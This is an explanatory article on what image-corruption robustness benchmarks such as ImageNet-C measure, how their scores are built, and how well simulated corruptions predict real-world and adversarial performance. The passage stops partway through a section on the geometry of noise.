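# What robustness benchmarks built from simulated image corruptions do and do not show

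## What a corruption benchmark is and what its score measures

A corruption benchmark is a test set for computer vision models. Its makers take photographs with known labels and run each one through algorithms that imitate natural degradations such as sensor noise, blur, fog or heavy compression. They then count how often a model still names the object correctly. Each change is called a simulated corruption, also called a "common corruption" or "natural-like noise" in the literature. The best-known corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Researchers still use it routinely. For example, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a way to improve results under corruption, reports scores on ImageNet-C and two of its successors.

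If a model keeps most of its accuracy on ImageNet-C, its developers can say that it does well on those images. They usually want to claim more, such as that it will cope with a foggy road, a cheaper camera, or a person trying to fool it. Each of these claims needs a different additional assumption, so this section starts with what goes into the score.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Out-of-distribution data are data of a kind that was absent from the training set or very rare in it. A distribution shift can occur without out-of-distribution data. For example, if a model was trained on millions of web images, some of them blurred, then a test set of only blurred images is a distribution shift, even though the training set already included blur. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), a proposed replacement for ImageNet-C,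 describes the intended kind of shift more narrowly as a covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between an image and its correct label stays the same, as when fog is added to a photo of a dog and the correct label is still "dog".

### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, divided into four groups, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Developers hold validation images back from training.

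| Group | Corruption types | Conditions they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discreteness of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, a textured window, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on a lens, daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, local stretching, upsampling, compression |

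Each corruption type has five severity levels, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph and 3.75 million test images in all. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption randomly within a level, so that no two images have the same fog cloud.

The code for most of these operations is simple. YAMLE, a Python library, includes an adapted copy. For Gaussian noise on a full-size image, this copy rescales the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, adds an independent random number to every colour value, and clips whatever falls outside the range. The standard deviation is 0.08 at the first severity and 0.38 at the fifth. For brightness, it raises one channel by between 0.1 and 0.5. For JPEG, it recompresses the picture at a quality setting that falls from 25 to 7. For fog, it adds a random fractal pattern and rescales the result, without any information about how far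 away objects are. All of these steps act on the picture after the camera has produced it.

"Severity 3" means the third setting that the designers chose for a given corruption type. Severity levels have no common unit across types, so the third level of fog may be harder or easier than the third level of pixelation.

### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness for a classifier $f$ as

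$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that ordinary images come from, and $C$ a set of corruption functions. The score is an expected accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under each corruption, averaged over the corruptions in $C$. The designers fix $C$ before anyone chooses a model to test, and the same $C$ is used for every model.

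They set this beside a common formulation of adversarial robustness:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The change $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to cause errors in this particular model. Here $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $b$ is the size limit. One common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. The formula gives the model's accuracy under whichever change within the limit hurts it most. Finding that change takes a search that depends on the model, whereas a corruption benchmark averages over a fixed list of corruptions.

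In the formula as Hendrycks and Dietterich print it, the minimum stands outside the probability, so a single $\delta$ has to serve for every image at once. The usual definition is stricter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, take the worst case separately for each input and average afterwards. Written as an accuracy, their version is

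$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the model survives every allowed change to that image and 0 otherwise. The order matters. Take two images and two allowed changes, and let one change fool the model only on the first image and the other only on the second. A single shared change leaves 50% accuracy; an attacker free to choose for each image leaves none. From here on, adversarial robustness means the stricter quantity: accuracy when each input may change in the worst way that a stated limit allows.

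The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, whereas finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation. Evaluators approximate it by running attacks, but an attack may fail only because it was weak.

The limit $b$ is one part of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks along the same lines. A threat model makes a security claim testable by specifying which successful attacks would count against it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that attack success rates obtained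 under different threat models are not directly comparable. ImageNet-C has no threat model because it has no attacker. The nearest equivalent is the list $C$, and a corruption score reported without that list is about as hard to interpret as an attack success rate reported without a threat model.

### From error rates to a single score

The published score differs a little from the definition. Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to put them on a common footing before averaging. They did this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

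$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean Corruption Error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 Corruption Errors and is normally written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

A model can earn a low mCE simply by being more accurate on every kind of image, clean ones included. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a second measure that looks only at the loss. With the brackets that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) supply in *Larger is not Better*, a survey of the field, it reads

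$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)},$$

and its average over the 15 types is the Relative mCE.

An invented example with two corruptions shows how the measures can disagree. The corrupted error rates below are averages over the five severities.

| Model | Clean error | Error under noise | Error under blur |
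|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| New model | 20% | 64% | 48% |

The new model's Corruption Errors are 64/80 for noise and 48/60 for blur. Both equal 80%, so its mCE is 80, compared with 100 for the reference. It therefore makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate by more. Noise adds 44 points, compared with 40 for the reference, and blur adds 28, compared with 20. Its Relative Corruption Errors are 110% and 140%, so its Relative mCE is 125.

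In the 2019 results, ResNet-50, a much more accurate network than AlexNet, had an mCE of 76.7 and a Relative mCE of 105.0. These figures are relative to AlexNet's results and are not error rates. Multiplying each of ResNet-50's Corruption Errors by AlexNet's error on the same corruption gives its error rates on corrupted images. ResNet-50's error rose about 37 points, from 23.9% on clean images to about 61% on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's rose about 35 points, from 43.5% to about 79%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress and that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed.

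That conclusion depends on measuring loss by subtraction. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) instead divides corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy. By that measure, on the 2019 figures, ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet about 37%, so ResNet-50 does clearly better. A third measure, effective robustness, is accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. It requires fitting a trend across many models, and *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) found that fit fragile when only a handful of architectures were available.

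A network's accuracy on clean images does not determine its mCE. DenseNet-121, another network in the 2019 comparison, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower Relative mCE (92.8). *uTHCD-C* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it applied the same method to handwritten Tamil characters, with VGG16-BN replacing AlexNet as the reference network. Two of its models, ShuffleNet and MnasNet, exceed 97% clean accuracy but have the worst mCE of the nine tested, at 1.55 and 1.85 times the reference.

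The 2019 numbers are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its seven-billion-parameter vision model scores 19.6 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better, and has 88.4% clean accuracy. The comparison with ResNet-50 is loose, since DINOv3 is a much larger model and takes images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the older tests used 224 by 224. In the same table, however, SigLIP 2 has slightly higher clean accuracy, 89.1%, but a far worse corruption score, 30.0, so a corruption benchmark still measures something that the ordinary test does not.

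### What the score rests on

The single score depends on several decisions that another team could reasonably have made differently. The most obvious is the list of corruptions. Wang and colleagues judge it too short to represent all real-world variation, and later benchmarks extend it. ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ adds ten types chosen to look unlike the original corruptions, and ImageNet-3DCC adds twelve, some of which use the three-dimensional layout of the scene. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) objects that such lists are based on what is convenient for benchmark design rather than on what causes bad images. The way corruptions are grouped is also a little arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich count brightness as weather, while Wang and colleagues put it under digital changes.

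Including many types of corruption is still useful because it can reveal harm that a benchmark made only of noise could miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a standard denoising filter to the images before classification, ResNet-50's mCE worsened from 76.7 to 82.1. They thought the likely cause was that the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise.

The formal definition weights each corruption by a probability that is supposed to approximate how often it occurs in the world. The published score gives each of the fifteen corruption types equal weight, so elastic distortion counts as much as fog, and Hendrycks and Dietterich report no survey of how common either is. Dividing by AlexNet's error adds a second set of weights. AlexNet's average error was 56.5% under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise. Cutting a model's error by ten percentage points therefore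 lowers its mCE by about 1.2 points for brightness but about 0.7 for impulse noise.

The imbalance is greater in the Relative mCE, because AlexNet lost only 13 points on brightness but nearly 49 on impulse noise. One extra point of loss on brightness therefore counts almost four times as much as one on impulse noise. ResNet-50's overall score of 105.0 combines corruptions on which it did worse than AlexNet, such as elastic distortion (146) and JPEG (132), with others on which it did better, such as fog (79) and brightness (62). *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* raises the general problem that a fixed reference model can affect which condition looks worst.

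Authors also differ in which severities they use, so two papers can each report an "ImageNet-C result" without sharing a single test image. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports only the fifth and harshest level, which comes to 750,000 images. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves that level out on the ground that the corruption often hides the object completely. If that is right, the assumption behind a covariate shift fails for part of the benchmark, because an image in which nobody can see the dog no longer supports the label "dog".

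The way the test images are stored also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved theirs as JPEG files, so every noisy image is also slightly compressed. In the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces in *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, these stored files are strongly preferred to corruptions that each laboratory computes afresh, because they give everyone the same test. Image size matters too. The code uses much gentler noise for images of 32 by 32 pixels, and an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reported that results on such small images did not predict results on larger ones.

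The benchmark is meant to measure how models handle novel corruptions, so its score assumes that the model was not trained on the corruptions in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn that fitting the benchmark's own types leads researchers to overestimate robustness. In the 2018 version they ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions, but in the 2019 version they discourage it and ask authors to disclose it. Both versions include four extra types, among them speckle noise and Gaussian blur, for tuning a model before testing. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* describes the benchmark as having 19 types, which matches the 15 tested types plus these four. The 2019 rules also allow training with other distortions such as uniform noise, which is fairly similar to Gaussian noise. Models can therefore differ in training exposure, meaning how much they saw the tested corruptions or similar ones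 during training, and the score does not show this difference.

### "General robustness gains"

Hendrycks and Dietterich state in their abstract that the benchmark covers common corruptions and perturbations, "not worst-case adversarial perturbations". A few pages later they write that better performance on it "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous".

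The two statements are compatible if "general" means general across corruptions of roughly this kind, which is also all that the stated reason can support. A varied list makes it harder to score well with a trick that works on only one type of corruption, as the denoising result shows. A gain across all 15 types is therefore some evidence of a gain on a similar type outside the list. The list's variety provides no such evidence about attacks, because an attacker does not choose from a list.

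But out of context, "general robustness" sounds like a property that a model has or lacks. The abstract encourages that reading by saying the paper will show which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* likewise calls robustness to common corruptions "an essential indicator" of a model's ability to generalise. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results show that a method can improve one kind of robustness while failing at another. Other researchers had already broken adversarial logit pairing as a defence against attacks, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it still made models markedly steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

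Readers may infer from a good corruption score that a model will do as well under real noise, blur and weather, resist an attacker, work on pictures from other cameras, and handle corruptions it has never seen. They may infer the last even when nobody outside the developer knows what the model saw in training. Each of these inferences needs its own evidence.

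## Whether simulated corruptions predict performance under real ones

Simulation has practical advantages over real test photographs. A developer with a labelled test set can add fog to every image by running a program, whereas photographing real fog means waiting for it and labelling the new images by hand. Simulation is also repeatable, and the designer can set the severity and change one thing at a time. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026), a study of camera tracking, points out that real driving recordings made in different weather also differ in route, traffic, camera response and motion. When a program adds fog to a recording, the route and the correct answers stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the fog.

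These advantages are useful only if results on simulated images carry over to real ones. There is fairly good evidence that model rankings carry over, and mixed evidence that the benefits of new training methods do. Accuracy levels have carried over only after calibration against real images.

### Street scenes in real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) makes the most direct comparison of simulated and real corruptions. It studies semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. The usual score is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over classes.

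All the models were trained on Cityscapes, which contains street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Agnihotri and colleagues tested them on Cityscapes validation images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. Earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong for this purpose. They then tested the same models on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar scenes at night and in real rain, snow and fog.

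The table gives the Pearson correlation between the two scores across models. The correlation is 1 if the models' scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

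Two other accuracy measures gave correlations between about 0.69 and 0.86 for the overall comparison. A model's worst score on any of the 15 corruption types predicted its ACDC score slightly better than its mean score did.

The result for night is probably weak because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. More surprisingly, simulated frost, which lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. Simulated snow predicted real snow best of all, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that the two look different to a person. So neither a corruption's name nor its appearance reliably indicates which real condition it stands in for.

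The individual correlations are also imprecise. The paper lists 26 combinations of network and architecture for Cityscapes. If these were independent, the 95% interval would run from about zero to 0.65 for the fog correlation of 0.349, and from about 0.53 to 0.89 for the overall correlation of 0.759. Models that share components are not fully independent. The overall relation is therefore much more secure than the result for fog, although both intervals are approximate.

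Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night do not support their conclusion that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers therefore do not need to photograph the real conditions. Elsewhere in the paper, they also say that simulated corruptions are not reliable for every type.

### Effective robustness

A larger study had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural distribution shifts. By a natural shift they mean a test set of unmodified images that differs from the original one. They used seven:

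- ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure behind the ImageNet test set
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes
- four tests made from video frames
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them

Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from ordinary accuracy. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%.

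To compare the two, they fitted a trend to 78 standard models, meaning models trained on ImageNet with no special attention to robustness. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta(x)$ the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

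Suppose the trend predicts that a model with 80% standard accuracy will score 68% on the shifted test, and that a model with 90% standard accuracy will score 80%. The first model in the example scored 75%, so its effective robustness is 75 − 68 = +7 points. The second scored 76%, so its effective robustness is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A positive value does not make a training method worth using, because the method may lower both standard and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same model without the method. Suppose the method produced the first model from one that scored 88% on the standard test and 78% on the shifted one. Its relative robustness is −3 points, because the method lowered shifted accuracy from 78% to 75% even though it moved the model above the trend.

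On ImageNetV2 the trend fits the standard models almost perfectly, so standard accuracy explains nearly all of the differences in their scores. Taori and colleagues then asked whether models that beat the trend under simulated corruption also beat it on natural shifts. They excluded the standard models, leaving only those with a robustness method or extra training data. The correlation was 0.24 for ImageNetV2, 0.06 for ObjectNet and 0.02 for ImageNet-A, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the four video tests. Video frames often contain motion blur and compression, which may explain part of the difference, but Taori and colleagues leave the question open.

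The gap can be large for individual models. They tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images in varied ways. It averaged 58.3% across the simulated corruptions, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was only 0.7 points higher than the ordinary model's. Its standard accuracy was slightly lower, so its accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by less than 0.7 points.

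The same two methods did, however, give an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Training on simulated JPEG compression also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 6.3 points on one of the video tests. Neither gain appeared consistently across the natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped on several of them, and it did not always help.

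Later studies have mostly qualified this result. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, so the weak correlation is partly due to which corruptions are usually chosen. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers, a common type of image network, trained in three ways, and again found a mismatch, with the training methods ranking differently on ImageNet-C than under natural shifts. A model trained from scratch scored 72.2% on ImageNet-C, above the 70.7–71.2% of fully trained models that had learned from another network. However, the comparison included only one model trained from scratch, and the paper's main claims do not depend on this comparison.

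### Ranking models and predicting the effect of a change

The findings of Agnihotri and colleagues and of Taori and colleagues are compatible because they concern different real conditions. ACDC contains actual snow and fog, while ImageNetV2 contains new photographs of everyday objects, so poor transfer to ImageNetV2 is weak evidence about transfer to real fog.

The two studies also measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores across models designed between 2015 and 2023. Newer models tend to be better at segmentation and so score higher on clean, corrupted and real bad-weather images. That alone can produce a high correlation. Taori and colleagues removed this common factor before looking for a relation. They would have found a strong relation too if they had used raw accuracy. As standard accuracy rises among their standard models, accuracy under corruption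 rises with it, from 22% for AlexNet to 42% for ResNet-50 and 60% for EfficientNet-B5, and standard accuracy almost fully determines accuracy on ImageNetV2.

If better models do better everywhere, the score on simulated corruptions helps in choosing among existing models. But the correlation across those models doesn't guarantee that a new training method that raises the simulated score will also raise the real one. The method may raise the simulated score in a way unrelated to general quality, such as by getting the model used to grainy images.

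Taori and colleagues found that robustness to simulated brightness changes was one of the better predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2, with a correlation of 0.56 on the stored ImageNet-C files. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on images with simulated brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the −0.36 of a ResNet-50 trained without them. They describe such relations as "not causal".

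A correlation between accuracy under simulated and real corruptions also doesn't establish how accurate a model will be under real ones. If every model scored half as well in real fog as in simulated fog, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but a model that scored 80% in simulated fog would score 40% in real fog.

The ACDC correlations do not settle whether a corruption score adds anything to the clean score. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 44 image classifiers. For real conditions, they used images from ImageNet-ES and its successor, which are ImageNet pictures photographed again from a screen or a print. They predicted the accuracy of each group of related models using a rule fitted to the other groups.

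| Information used | Average error, screen | Average error, print |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy only | 4.87 points | 6.62 points |
| Clean accuracy plus simulated results | 2.69 points | 3.03 points |

This is the best evidence that simulated corruptions contain information about real conditions that clean accuracy lacks. But the added information included the models' confidence, so the improvement does not come from corruption accuracy alone. The conditions were also mild, with the models averaging at least 40% accuracy. And the rule was fitted to the other models' performance on real photographs, so it could not have predicted accuracy levels from simulation alone.

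Wei and colleagues also found a use for simulation that does not depend on predicting accuracy levels. They took images that a model classified correctly when clean and ranked them by how much confidence the model kept in the right answer under simulated corruption. The fifth with the least remaining confidence contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on mild prints, compared with 58% and 36% when images were ranked by confidence on the clean versions. A developer with a small budget for real tests could use such a ranking to decide which pictures to photograph first. But under the harshest print conditions, the ranking was close to chance.

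### Corruptions that move together

Many of the 15 corruption types in the average test nearly the same thing. An image can be split into broad shapes (low spatial frequencies), which change slowly from pixel to pixel, and fine detail (high spatial frequencies), which changes quickly. Noise hides fine detail under random variation, blur smooths it away, and pixelation and JPEG compression discard much of it. A model that relies heavily on fine texture will do badly on all of them. Training it on one of these corruptions can teach it to rely less on texture, which helps with the others.

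Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured this. Their corruption overlapping score uses three copies of one network. The first trains on ordinary images plus images with corruption $c_1$, the second on ordinary images plus images with $c_2$, and the third, the standard model, on ordinary images only. Let $R^m_c$ be the accuracy of model $m$ under corruption $c$ divided by its clean accuracy. The score is

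$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\mathrm{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose the standard model keeps 50% of its accuracy under blur, a blur-trained model keeps 90%, and a noise-trained model keeps 60%. Noise training then adds 10 points and blur training adds 40, so the fraction is 0.25. If blur training gives half the benefit of noise training when the test is noise, the second fraction is 0.5, and the overlapping score is the average of the two, 0.375. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either corruption doesn't help with the other.

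Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The three noises overlapped strongly, and noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped substantially. Two different network designs gave very similar results. But the overlap is far from complete. Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on individual corruptions and found that robustness to one type mostly did not carry over to the rest.

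Laugros and colleagues then split ImageNet-C into two groups. One held the eight corruptions with the most overlap (the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation), and the other held the remaining seven. They added two corruptions of their own that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints over the edges of the picture, and "obstruction" covers a random square. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and four models with better ImageNet-C scores. The four were AugMix, DeepAugment, SIN+IN (which also trains on images with altered textures) and ANT (which trains on noise). The table gives errors relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

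| Model | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods gained more on the overlapping types. Three of the four were worse than the ordinary network on both new corruptions, and DeepAugment, the best of them on ImageNet-C, was the worst on border and obstruction. This is direct evidence that a high ImageNet-C score does not imply robustness to every simple image change, let alone to real conditions.

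The weighting can also decide which method looks better. Averaged over all 15 types, ANT has the lower error, about 64 compared with about 66 for AugMix. If the eight overlapping types are counted as one, AugMix has the lower error, 65 compared with 67 for ANT. Counting them as one goes too far, since they are not identical, but nothing in the benchmark justifies counting them as eight either.

A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for how much independent information an average contains. If $n$ equally variable measurements have an average pairwise correlation $r$, their mean is as precise as the mean of

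$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent measurements. For 15 types and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 15/5.2, or about 2.9. The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because the true figure depends on the models and the task. Still, it shows that even moderate correlation removes most of the reassurance that comes from a long list.

There is still a good reason to keep overlapping corruption types in a benchmark. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, keeps corruptions that produce similar model rankings because similar results can have different causes. Two such corruptions may arise at different stages of image capture and need different fixes. This is a reason to publish the score for each type, but it does not make the plain average a better summary.

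### Adding depth

Many of the ImageNet-C operations ignore the layout of the scene. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, designed a set of 20 corruptions, most of which use it. Fog is the clearest case. In their model, the colour at pixel $x$ is

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,(1-t(x)),\qquad t(x)=e^{-k\,d(x)},$$

where $R$ is the clean image, $A$ the light scattered by the fog, $d$ the distance to the object and $k$ the thickness of the fog. With $k$ at 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 82% of its own colour and a lorry 100 metres away keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's fog contains no such relation, which may be why it predicted real fog so poorly in the segmentation study.

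Blur also depends on depth. If the camera moves sideways, near objects blur more than distant ones, and a lens focused on the foreground blurs only the background. Kar and colleagues use another neural network to estimate depth in photographs that have no depth measurements.

They then tested models from the ImageNet-C leaderboards on an ImageNet version of their benchmark. Errors rose markedly, even for models trained with varied distortions. The models ranked in a similar order as on ImageNet-C, with some exceptions. ANT beats AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two did about equally well on the new benchmark. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less on the new benchmark than on ImageNet-C.

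Kar and colleagues saw the same limited transfer when they trained their own models to estimate which way each surface in a room faces. Further training with the flat corruptions cut a model's error on flat corruptions by about 10%, but its error on depth-aware ones by only 3%. When the training also included depth-aware images, error on depth-aware corruptions fell by about 12% instead of 3%.

None of this proves that depth-aware corruptions match real ones. Kar and colleagues had too few labelled real photographs to check, so they compared their focus effects with another kind of simulation, images made in commercial effects software. A model's errors on the two correlated at 0.80, while its errors on the flat version of the blur correlated less well with those on the commercial images.

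Other researchers have checked realism by appearance. CrowdCC adjusts its simulated rain and snow so that selected image statistics fall within the range found in real photographs, and states that this does not test whether model rankings carry over to real conditions. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had images judged on whether they show the intended weather. Clear-day scenes with rain added by the Qwen model passed 93.3% of the time, the same rate as real rain photographs from ACDC. Such checks can catch a clearly unrealistic simulation. But simulated snow predicted real performance well in the segmentation study although it did not look realistic, so appearance and predictive value have to be tested separately.

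Thomas and colleagues compared flat, depth-aware and real conditions in one study. The task was to estimate a camera's path from its video, as robots and self-driving cars need to do. They made 115 corrupted versions of one driving sequence, ran two neural-network trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, and measured how far the estimated path strayed from the true one.

Whether DPVO or DROID-SLAM did better depended on the type of simulation. DPVO had the lower error in 30 of 43 comparisons with flat corruptions. DROID-SLAM had the lower error in all 33 comparisons with more physical corruptions, most of which follow Kar and colleagues' depth-aware designs. It also had the lower error in 14 of 15 comparisons that combined two effects, such as rain and altered contrast. Thomas and colleagues then compared the combined effects with real recordings.

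| Simulated condition | Better tracker, simulated | Real condition | Better tracker, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 17.96 m | Rain | DROID-SLAM by 16.40 m |
| Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 2.27 m | Winter morning | DROID-SLAM by 5.15 m |
| Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM by 5.51 m | Cloudy evening | DPVO by 10.85 m |

Two matches out of three is weak evidence, since coin tosses would do at least as well half the time. Each condition also had only one real recording, on a different route from the simulated one. To explain the failure in the evening, Thomas and colleagues point to headlights, uneven lighting, automatic exposure and camera noise, none of which a uniform change of brightness and contrast reproduces. Flat brightness and flat contrast changes, applied separately, had favoured DPVO at every severity tested, so these cruder simulations happened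 to predict the evening result correctly.

Higher severity settings did not reliably increase error either. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as simulated rain went from the first level to the fifth. None of the simulated settings predicted the size of the error on a real road.

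## Why low error under random noise does not rule out adversarial examples

A network can classify almost every noisy copy of an image correctly and still fail on a tiny change that an attacker chooses. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both cases on a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They added random noise of at most 0.03 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network correctly classified 97.64% of the noisy copies of images it had classified correctly without noise. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was 0.0%. Much of this gap comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

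### Images as points

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in 3,072-dimensional space, and changing the image moves the point. The length of the move, called the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ length, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A move of length 0.5, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A person would hardly notice this change.

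*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) describes robustness to noise and robustness to attacks in terms of the same error set $E$, which contains every point the model gets wrong. A noise test estimates the share of noisy copies that fall in $E$. An attack searches for the point of $E$ nearest to the clean image, and an adversarial example is a point of $E$ very close to that image.

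Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of an image's $n$ coordinates. The squared length of the noise vector averages $n\sigma^2$ and, when $n$ is large, varies little relative to that average. Nearly all noisy copies therefore lie close to a sphere of radius $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ around the clean image. For CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 5.54, and about 95% of noisy copies lie at a distance between 5.4 and 5.7 from the clean image.

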